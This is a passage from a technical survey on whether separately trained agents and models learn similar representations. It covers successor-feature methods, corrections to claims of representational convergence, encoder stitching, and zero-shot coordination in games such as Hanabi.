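The method fails if the new reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. Say the robot's features count keys and apples but ignore the keys' colour, and its new goal is to collect red keys. One corridor has three red keys and an apple, and another has three blue keys and an apple. The expected counts are (3, 1) for both, so any choice of weights gives both corridors the same value. If half the keys in the robot's experience were red, the weight that best fits the new reward is 0.5 per key. The robot then values each corridor at 1.5, though the true values are 3 and 0.

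Rewards for combinations of objects cause a different problem. A goal might give 1 point for ending up with at least one key and at least one apple. A policy that always collects three keys and one apple gets the point every time, while one that collects six keys half the time and two apples the other half never gets it. Ignoring discounting, both policies have the same expected counts of three keys and one apple, so the robot can't use those counts to tell which policy is better. It would need a new feature for holding both objects, and it would have to learn how often each policy ends up with both.

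Even with the right features, the robot has expected counts only for policies it has already learned. The best policy for a new goal may not be among them.

#### Learning the features as well

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed a method in 2021 that doesn't need features chosen by hand. Their paper's title, *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, states the ambition. The method is called forward-backward, after the two functions it learns. It starts from the successor measure, which *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) defines as the expected discounted number of visits to each state $s$ after the agent takes action $a_0$ in state $s_0$:

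$$M^\pi(s_0,a_0,s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid s_0, a_0, \pi).$$

The agent approximates this as a product of two learned lists of $d$ numbers,

$$M^{\pi_z}(s_0,a_0,s) \approx F(s_0,a_0,z) \cdot B(s),$$

where $z$ is a code for the current goal and $\pi_z$ is the policy for that code. In a finite environment, the value of an action is the reward in each state times the expected visits to it, summed over all states. Substituting the approximation gives

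$$Q(s_0,a_0) \approx F(s_0,a_0,z) \cdot \sum_s r(s)\,B(s).$$

The agent can therefore turn any reward function into a code by setting $z = \sum_s r(s)B(s)$ and then pick the action with the highest $F \cdot z$. In practice, it estimates this sum from a sample of states.

$B$ represents a state the same way for every goal, but $F$ has to change with the goal because where the agent will go depends on what it is trying to do. Comparing the agent's activity across goals would therefore show a task-independent representation in $B$ but not in $F$, even though both belong to a system designed for every reward.

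The agent also can't distinguish every reward if $d$ is smaller than the number of states. With 1,000 states and $d = 50$, there are at least 950 independent ways to change the reward function without changing $z$, and the agent behaves the same under all of them.

#### Behavioural foundation models

Researchers call an agent a behavioural foundation model if it learns from a large set of experience without rewards and can then pursue a wide range of goals immediately. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), researchers have extended these models to control humanoid robots and used them to imitate behaviour from a few demonstrations.

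*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether a simpler kind of training is enough. The agent learns features by predicting its own representation of the next state. Representing different states similarly can make this prediction easier, but the resulting features work badly for new goals. With a penalty that keeps the features distinct, the results were competitive with methods that estimate successor measures. Training without a reward evidently doesn't guarantee a representation that suits many goals, since the training also needs to keep the representations of different states distinct.

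Most of these methods train a policy that takes the goal as an input alongside the representation. *ABI* instead learns one representation from each set of experience and uses it to choose among actions that other, frozen policies propose. This more clearly separates what an agent knows about its environment from how it acts on a goal.

The success of such agents shows that one system can serve many goals when researchers train it to. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, which are rewarded only for pursuing the goals they are given in training.

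### What a failed test leaves open

An agent can fail at a new goal even if it has a perfect model of its environment. Warrier and colleagues showed this by giving an agent the actual program behind each AutumnBench world. It still did significantly worse than people on all three tests. In the planning test, for example, it searched no more than ten steps ahead, so it could miss a goal that took longer to reach. A researcher who saw only its scores might have concluded that it didn't know the rules.

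An agent may also fail to recognize that its knowledge is relevant. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The models' answers were mostly poor. Newton's law of gravitation must appear many times in their training text, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

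Prompt wording can also affect scores. On 24 AutumnBench problems, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged between 6% and 26% depending on which of four prompts it received, though some of that range could be chance because there were so few problems.

Poor exploration is another possible cause, since an agent can't learn a rule it never triggers. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules while exploring, compared with 92.5% for people. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more rules, but the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.40). People also used the reset button far more often, and often repeated similar actions afterwards, as if checking a guess. The models may have seen most of the rules without working out what they were.

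### What a successful test leaves open

An agent can succeed at a new goal by learning quickly after the goal changes. In AutumnBench's planning test, the agent acts in the world it has just explored and sees the result of every move, so it can fill gaps in its knowledge during the test. Freezing a language model's weights wouldn't prevent this, because the model can still learn from the text in its input. The agent's first few actions under the new goal are better evidence of what it already knew, because it has had little feedback to learn from.

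Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether a network's success on a new task comes from prior knowledge, so an untrained network is a natural comparison. In another of the Othello tests, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to judge whether black had more pieces along the edge of the board. The transformer already trained on Othello reached 99.6%, but the untrained transformer reached 96.7%, so the first score is not strong evidence of prior knowledge.

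A new goal may also be easy to reach without much knowledge of the environment. Random actions solved nine of the AutumnBench planning problems every time, so success on those problems is very little evidence that an agent understands its environment.

Researchers could narrow down the explanations by changing an agent's goal and probing its activity. For example, they could train an agent only to fetch keys, then ask it to fetch red objects, using an instruction it can follow. If it fails but a probe can decode colour from its activity, the agent has the information but isn't using it. If it succeeds only after some practice, a probe fitted before that practice could help show whether the agent already represented colour or had to learn it.

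## Measuring how alike separately trained networks are

The best-known claim that separately trained networks end up alike is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024), which concerns models of images and text, not agents. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models arranged the same inputs more similarly, even when one model had learned from images and the other from text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations across models among the universal phenomena that such a theory should explain.

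### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 photographs with captions. They gave each photograph to an image model and its caption to a language model, and treated the two together as one input. For each input, they found the $k$ other inputs that the image model represented as nearest, did the same for the language model, and counted how many appeared in both lists. For networks $A$ and $B$ and $n$ inputs, the score is

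$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\right|,$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in network $A$.

If the two networks are unrelated, the neighbours in $B$ are in effect a random draw from the other $n-1$ inputs, so the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$. With $k = 10$ and 1,001 inputs, they share about 1% of neighbours, or one neighbour for every ten inputs.

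The choice of $k$ can change the result completely. In the earlier example of four objects, the key-fetcher and the red-fetcher disagree about every object's nearest neighbour, so the overlap at $k = 1$ is 0%, below the chance level of 33%. At $k = 2$, the overlap is 100%. For example, both agents' lists for the red key contain the blue key and the red apple. The score does not depend on which neighbour on a list is closer, or by how much.

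### Removing chance agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike regardless of what they learned.

One is width. CKA, the measure Park used to compare networks trained on different map tasks, doesn't average zero for unrelated networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives its average over random pairings of the inputs as

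$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{p_A\, p_B}}{n-1},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the networks' effective numbers of dimensions, which are high when activity varies about equally in many directions. With 1,001 inputs, two unrelated networks with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.10, and two with 400 would score about 0.40. Someone who looked only at these scores would conclude that networks converge as they grow.

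Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. By chance alone, the highest of 2,304 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that most photographs go with the wrong captions. They repeat the whole calculation, including the search over layers, for many shuffles. They then set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated networks would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

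$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using the same number of captioned photographs as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability. Procrustes distance measures the mismatch left after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

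| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Neighbour overlap kept its trend, which makes sense because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$, not on the width of the networks. But a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

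*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the two networks' cosine similarities for each pair of neighbours had to match more closely, alignment fell and the advantage of larger image models faded.

### Whether the convergence is only local

Correcting for chance can itself remove a trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that when researchers take the highest score over all layers and then correct it, the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level. Suppose two small models have a CKA of 0.28 and a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones have a CKA of 0.46 and a threshold of 0.40. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

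The paper tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with image models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained after correction. When the researchers compared only middle layers or only last layers, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. Convergence in overall geometry therefore remains possible, but the evidence is weak. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which the researchers had not predicted.

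Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on seemingly minor choices. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in each network's activity before comparing networks. In BLOOMZ's middle layers, the trend in overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it, and the trend in CKA reversed in the same way. One model family at one depth can't overturn the result for 204 pairs, but claims about convergence need to hold when such choices change.

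The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that it falls sharply on larger sets of images if $k$ stays fixed. *From Plato to Aristotle* found the same for pairs of an image model and a language model, whose median overlap at $k = 10$ fell from 9.1% with 256 images to 0.85% with 16,384. But a larger set also makes the test stricter. A kitchen's nearest neighbours might be any other kitchens among 256 photographs, but kitchens with the same cupboards among 16,384. Chance agreement fell even faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so relative to chance the overlap rose from about twice the expected level to about 14 times. When $k$ grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed roughly stable.

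Language models that differed only in their random seeds showed almost no decline at a fixed $k$. They agreed on both fine and coarse distinctions, whereas the image and language models agreed mainly on coarse ones.

### When the training objective leaves the geometry open

Two networks can learn the same task from the same data and still arrange their inputs differently, because later layers can undo many changes to a representation. An autoencoder is a simple example. Its encoder $E$ compresses an input, and its decoder $W$ reconstructs the input from the result. In a linear autoencoder, both are matrices. If $V$ is any invertible matrix, then

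$$(W V^{-1})(V E) = W E,$$

so an encoder that stretches one feature tenfold works just as well with a decoder that shrinks it tenfold. The reconstruction error gives the network no reason to prefer either version, and more data doesn't change this.

*From Plato to Aristotle* trained linear autoencoders to test what determines which representation a network learns. With ordinary gradient descent, it depended on the random starting weights. None of 48 pairs of runs met the paper's standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they had. With weight decay, a common technique that penalizes large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples. The similarity between two networks can therefore depend on the training method, even when the architecture and data stay the same.

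Larger networks didn't fully follow this theory. Image networks trained on 250,000 pictures without weight decay still agreed on neighbours in all 96 pairs of runs, contrary to the paper's prediction. Another experiment used two objectives that both teach a network to represent altered copies of an image as alike. The theory predicted that networks trained on either objective would agree on neighbours, but after 500,000 images, none of the 64 pairs with different objectives did. Even local convergence therefore isn't guaranteed when the objective changes. This result resembles the difference that Halvagal and colleagues found between DQN and PPO agents in one maze.

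### When an agent's choices shape its representation

An image model usually learns from data that someone else collected, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's policy determines what it sees. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make two agents diverge even when they have the same environment and reward.

Their argument relies on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Their smallest example can be pictured as a robot that has to report the readings of three dials but can store only two numbers. In the south room, it needs dials 1 and 3 half the time and dials 2 and 3 the other half. In the east room, it needs either dials 1 and 3 or dials 1 and 2. It earns a base reward of 0 in the south room and 0.5 in the east room, minus the squared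 errors in its reports.

A robot that always goes south never needs dials 1 and 2 together, so it can safely store them along the same direction. A robot that always goes east can do the same with dials 2 and 3. The table gives the average reward for each arrangement.

| Dials that share a direction | South room | East room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A robot that starts with a strong preference for the south room adapts its representation to that room. The east room then looks worse, at −0.5 against 0, so the robot avoids it even more. It would earn 0.5 if it went east and adapted again, but nothing in its experience shows this. Occasional visits don't help, because sharing a direction between dials 1 and 2 remains the best arrangement until the robot goes east about 38% of the time.

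In this example, the robot's initial preference decides which arrangement it ends up with. *From Plato to Aristotle*, which shares several authors with the paper on traps, works out what this means for comparing agents. If each run has a probability $q$ of starting on the side that leads south, two independent runs end with the same arrangement with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If both sides are equally likely, only half of all pairs agree. A researcher comparing two such agents might think the task caused a difference that came from their first few choices.

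Shi and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO on this problem. Some agents began with a low probability of going east and others with a high one, and all continued to get some training data from both rooms. With only two dimensions, the two groups mixed their features differently, and 4 of the 100 agents with a low initial probability ended up preferring the east room, compared with all 100 of the others. With 64 dimensions, features interfered little with each other and every agent ended up preferring the east room.

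The divergence thus depended on scarce capacity as well as the data. Real networks have many more dimensions but also many more features to store, so it is hard to say which case they resemble. Shi and colleagues improved agents in several standard environments by training them more on neglected situations, but they acknowledge that these gains don't show that superposition caused the problem.

The same remedy could make agents more alike. In the three-dial example, agents that keep training on enough stored experience from the better room all reach the same arrangement, provided that room's base reward is higher by more than 7/16. The difference in the example is 0.5, slightly above this threshold.

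#### Systems built from language models

The section on agents in *From Plato to Aristotle* concerns a different kind of agent, a language model that uses tools or works with other models. Researchers sometimes use the cosine similarity of such agents' outputs to measure how redundant the agents are. If every output follows the same template, this similarity is high even for answers to unrelated questions. *From Plato to Aristotle* proposes subtracting the similarity between answers to mismatched questions, which could change which team of agents looks more diverse.

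Agents can also perform equally well without succeeding at the same tasks. In six runs of one version of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs, the share of problems solved varied by at most 1.4 percentage points. The published figures imply that, of the problems solved by at least one of two runs, only about half were solved by both. For example, two runs that each solved 30 of 100 problems would have 20 in common. These are all differences in outputs, though, and agents with identical internal representations could differ just as much if they chose their words at random.

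### Joining one agent's encoder to another's controller

Researchers can test directly whether one network could use another's representation, which a similarity score doesn't measure, by stitching, the method described earlier of connecting one agent's encoder to another agent's controller. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes early experiments from 2023, in which encoders and controllers for a racing game worked together despite being trained with different background colours. Also in 2023, Jian and colleagues joined parts of robot-arm controllers, using simple measurements instead of images.

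These experiments used relative representations, which describe each frame by its similarity to fixed reference images called anchors. The controller in the 2024 racing experiments took the same kind of representation as input. Ricciardi and colleagues compared about 800 matching frames from agents trained with green grass and others trained with red grass. The raw representations of matching frames had little in common, but the relative ones were very similar. The relative representations also matched across parts of the track that looked alike.

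During training, the encoder's representation of the anchors changes whenever the encoder does. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that the controller's input therefore drifts while the controller is still learning to use it. Ricciardi and colleagues steadied the input with a moving average of the anchors' representations. Their later method, the affine map, avoids this drift by joining agents that have already finished training.

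The table below compares joined agents whose encoders were trained on different views, whereas the earlier table varied the controller's task. Every joined agent has a controller trained on green grass with the usual camera, and drives in the setting where its encoder was trained. The first column of scores is for ordinary agents, whose encoder and controller were trained together in that setting.

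| Encoder's setting | Trained whole | Joined directly | Joined by relative representations | Joined by an affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red grass | 854 | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Blue grass | 852 | 137 | 791 | 839 |
| Green grass, distant camera | 872 | 152 | 527 | 714 |

Changing the grass colour barely reduces performance once the researchers translate between the two agents' representations. Moving the camera reduces it more, perhaps because that changes what each image shows and not just its colours.

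Training on varied colours didn't make encoders interchangeable. Ricciardi and colleagues also trained agents on tracks whose grass changed colour, then directly joined parts from different agents. The combined agents' average scores ranged from −67 to 13. The original agents had learned to cope with several colours, but each encoded what it saw in its own way.

Because an affine map can stretch and skew a representation as well as rotate it, successful stitching is better evidence that two networks encode the same information than that they arrange it the same way. The researchers also have to supply matching images, by recolouring a picture or replaying the same actions in both settings. Stitching in an untrained encoder with the same kind of map would show how much of the success depends on learning.

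Representations may be fairly similar even when stitching fails. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that the results in Lunar Lander were poor because a slight mismatch can send the spacecraft off course and into a crash. A racing car has more chances to correct its steering.

### From image and language models to agents

The evidence from image and language models is hard to apply to agents. People chose the scene in each photograph and the words of the caption that describes it. Two large models may also have learned from much of the same internet material. As Gröger and colleagues note, earlier work attributes convergence partly to the data, so their 204 pairs can't show what happens when each network gathers its own training data.

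The racing agents gathered their own data, but any competent driver sees the same road, bends and grass. The robots in the two-room example gathered different data because they made different choices. These results suggest that separately trained agents will be more alike if their policies lead to similar experiences, or if they have enough capacity to represent features separately. Shared goals matter partly because they produce similar behaviour.

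Researchers could test this by recording one agent's experience and training a second agent on the recording, while a third explores for itself. They would then show all three the same states and compare their neighbour overlap. If the second agent resembled the first much more than the third did, shared experience would be the likely cause. All three should use the same learning method, one suited to recorded data, so that the algorithm doesn't cause the difference.

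Such a comparison would need a stricter baseline than the one for photographs. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so frame 100 will have frames 99 and 101 among its nearest neighbours in almost any network. Two agents could share many neighbours even if they had learned nothing in common. The shuffling test assumes that inputs are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped inputs need shuffles that preserve the groups. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing frames far apart in time. They should also measure each agent's overlap with an untrained network, as in the earlier comparisons.

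## Agents with and without a common prior

A person playing an unfamiliar video game already expects to climb ladders, avoid fire and use keys on doors, while a reinforcement-learning agent with random starting weights has no such expectations. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these expectations help by changing a game's appearance while keeping its rules the same.

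### Disguising a video game

In one experiment, people played a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. They received no instructions, and the only feedback came when they finished. Forty people took just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version whose textures hid which objects were ladders and which were dangers, and they took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A curiosity-driven learning agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version. It had no expectations about ladders or fire, so the new textures didn't slow it down.

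The researchers then built a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and enemies, and had 120 people play each of several disguised versions. The table gives averages.

| What the disguise hid or changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object was | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What each object was, with misleading pictures instead | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which surfaces a player could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
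| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Which blocks were objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Objects, their meanings, surfaces and likenesses | 20 | 40 |

Very general expectations helped players most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell objects from background than when they could see the objects but not identify them. The last row probably understates the difficulty, because many people gave up before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay.

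These expectations also made people behave alike. In the undisguised game, nearly all players reached the key before the door. When the key and the door were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. The layout was the same, so the agreement in the first version came mostly from what players already knew about keys. (The same association can mislead, as it may have done when a language model made detours for a useless key.)

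The larger game was too hard for learning agents at the time, so people and agents were compared only on the small game. That agent had also never played any other game. An agent trained on many games with ordinary ladders might have slowed down too.

### Learning a rule or its statistics

Perhaps an agent could learn such expectations from enough related tasks. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) tested this with a tile game in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*. The player sees a seven-by-seven grid with one red tile showing and has to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, simple rules arranged the red tiles in a chain, a tree or a loop.

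An agent that did well on these boards might have learned the rules, or only how red tiles tend to cluster. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers made a second set of boards with similar local statistics but no such rules. They trained a neural network to predict each tile of the rule-made boards from all the others. They then started with random boards and repeatedly resampled every tile according to the network's predictions. The two sets did not differ significantly in their balance of red and blue or in how often neighbouring tiles matched.

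People did better on the rule-made boards than on the others, while agents did worse on them. The researchers had trained separate agents on each set for a million games, while the 25 people who played each set had no training. People still uncovered fewer blue tiles than the agents on both sets. Some boards in the second set followed the rules by chance, and people did better on those too, while the agents showed no significant difference.

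In one example, once people had worked out that the red tiles formed a chain, they followed it without a mistake, while the agents kept trying tiles off the chain. Changing the agents' architecture to make spatial patterns easier to learn improved their scores but made the difference between them and people clearer.

Training on boards with a simple structure doesn't guarantee that an agent will represent that structure. People and agents faced the same boards with the same aim, but seem to have relied on different descriptions of them. The second set of boards, however, came from a neural network's predictions, which may have made it especially easy for another neural network to learn. This could account for some of the agents' advantage on that set, but not for their mistakes on the chain.

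### How people coordinate without talking

A common prior matters even more when agents have to match each other's choices. Suppose two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they name the same one. If they chose at random, they would succeed 1% of the time. But *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) explains that people often converge on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100. These numbers stand out for reasons unrelated to the prize, and the economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points.

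Aharon and colleagues describe this with a salience function, $S_p(e)$, which measures how much option $e$ stands out to player $p$. Each player chooses the option with the highest value. If both players have the same function and a single option has the highest value, they will match. If 50 stands out most to one player and 100 to the other, they will fail to match, even though both know all the numbers and understand the rules.

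Focal points therefore depend on the ordering of the players' representations and not only on their content.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show what happens when players have no shared sense of what stands out. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one.

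An agent trained by self-play, meaning with a copy of itself as its partner, quickly learns to pull one of the nine and earns 1 every time. Another agent trained separately does the same, but probably with a different lever. If each run settles on one of the nine at random, the expected reward in cross-play, where agents from separate runs play together, is

$$9 \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} \times 1 = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11.$$

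Two agents that both pull the tenth lever earn 0.9. Self-play avoids this lever because it pays slightly less during training.

The tenth lever can be the better choice even when a player thinks the partner probably won't pull it. If the player thinks the partner will pull it with probability $p$, and will otherwise pull one of the other nine at random, pulling it is worth $0.9p$ and pulling any other lever is worth $(1-p)/9$. The tenth lever is therefore better when $p$ exceeds about 11%.

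#### Why the nine levers have no order

Swapping any two of the nine levers leaves all the rewards the same, so a player who knows only the rewards has no reason to prefer one of them. Any preference has to come from outside the game, perhaps from a number painted on a lever or its distance from the door. In training, it comes from the random seed. The seed settles the choice within one run, but another run has a different seed and may settle on a different lever.

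Players could agree on the lever numbered 1 if both saw the same numbers and both thought of 1 as the natural choice. They would then agree only because they are alike, as Harwood argued about concepts in general. The tenth lever is different because its lower reward singles it out, though the players still need a common reason to accept that reward.

In the lever game, two agents could represent all ten levers identically and make the same accurate predictions of the reward for each pair of choices, yet pull different levers because they settled an arbitrary choice differently. A low cross-play score therefore doesn't prove that agents have different world models.

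MDP homomorphisms don't help either. An agent can use them to merge the nine levers into one kind of action, but, as Hu and colleagues point out, merging symmetrical options doesn't help it predict which one its partner will choose.

#### Training an agent for an unknown partner

Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, removes arbitrary choices during training. It uses every relabelling $\phi$ of states and actions that leaves the game unchanged, and looks for the pair of policies with the highest return when a random relabelling scrambles one player's policy:

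$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the pair's expected return, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now has a partner whose "fourth lever" could be any of the nine, so it earns 0.11 on average. The tenth lever stays the same under every relabelling, and agents trained this way chose it both in training and with new partners.

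The agents still rely on a common prior, however. Their designers have to identify the game's symmetries and agree in advance to use the same training method.

Even other-play is not always enough for agents to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game with two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice before making their second. If they match in the first round, they could both repeat that choice or both switch to the other lever. Both plans are optimal under other-play, but an agent that repeats will fail to coordinate with an agent that switches.

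### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in order, and they can use a limited number of hints to reveal the colour or rank of cards in a partner's hand. Agents trained together can give these hints secret meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card.

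Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network architectures and three seeds. All the methods build on the Simplified Action Decoder algorithm. Other-play used the fact that swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each card was safe to play, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
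|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have almost equal self-play scores, but the agents in the first row could hardly play with one another. In one case, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

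The result from the extra task is more interesting for shared representations, because the task gave every agent a reason to encode the same facts about the cards, though it didn't involve partners or symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that this encouraged the agents to act on those facts instead of private codes. Adding the task raised the cross-play score even more than other-play did. The lever game shows that agents can represent the same facts and still fail to coordinate, but in Hanabi having common facts to act on evidently helped.

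Coordination under other-play also depended on network architecture. Agents with the simplest network coordinated almost perfectly, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. Other-play ruled out only codes that depend on particular colours. One agent still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works just as well after any swap of colours.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an agent trained by self-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. Still, it scored far less with people than agents trained by the same method scored with each other in cross-play. Other-play training removes arbitrary codes but doesn't teach an agent the conventions that people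 already use.

Newer methods do better in cross-play. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the best methods score above 24 points, while experienced human players score above 20.

### Building in a way to compare hints and actions

Another approach is to give agents a network that makes some conventions easier to learn than others. For example, a player holds a red 1 and a blue 2, and a partner who wants the player to choose the red 1 can show either a red 3 or a blue 3. Most people would show the red 3, but two agents trained together could do just as well by showing blue to mean red. If the network receives each card only as an arbitrary code number, neither convention is more natural.

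The network could instead receive the colour and rank of the card it sees and of each card it might choose, all in the same format. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) compared architectures that receive such descriptions. Those that processed observations and actions together using attention, which relates parts of the input to one another, were better at using the features that observations and actions share to coordinate. The similarity between a red hint and a red card is part of the game, but the agents needed a suitable architecture to use it.

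Such an architecture doesn't fully determine the convention. "Choose the card that matches" and "choose the card that doesn't" depend on the same comparison, so separately trained agents could still learn opposite rules.

### Language models as partners

Language models have a different kind of common prior. Models from different developers learn from large and probably overlapping collections of human text, so the same options might stand out to them. Researchers have tested this by asking models to coordinate without communicating.

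#### Questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models a set of multiple-choice questions that economists had used with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, participants just picked an option. In another, they earned points only if they picked the same option as a partner.

The researchers measured agreement with a normalised coordination index. If $n_j$ of $n$ participants choose option $j$, and there are $m$ options, the index is

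$$\text{NCI} = m \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j(n_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The sum is the chance that two randomly selected participants made the same choice. The index averages 1 if everyone chooses at random and equals $m$ if everyone agrees. The table gives average scores for people, three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
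| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they were trying to match, but the models agreed only slightly more. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar habits rather than from working out what a partner would choose. The models' scores also include repeated runs of the same model, which should tend to agree.

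Agreement was lower among a pool of seven models from three developers than within a family. The mixed group stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose options in the middle of a range or the first option listed. Choosing the first option works only if partners see the same list in the same order.

One question had five times of the week as options, and most people trying to match a partner's answer chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers. When the researchers told the models to answer as someone from Nottingham paired with another person from Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time, and their index rose to 4.74 out of 5.

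Another question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models mostly chose whichever option came first. When prompted to prefer an option unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They evidently already had this information but didn't prioritise it until prompted to. This resembles the distinction between content and ordering, although it concerns the models' answers rather than their internal activity.

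Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first item in a shuffled list.

#### A light bulb with two possible meanings

Hayler and colleagues tested stronger models on several small games, including one called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning on a light or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game for a reward of a point or less.

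If "on" means cat to both players, or dog to both, they earn 10 every time. The rules favour neither meaning, so two strangers who each pick one at random would average 0. Removing the wall, which corresponds to the tenth lever, guarantees 5.

The researchers asked five models to write programs that play both roles, and told them the programs would have to play with others written independently. The table gives average scores.

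| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
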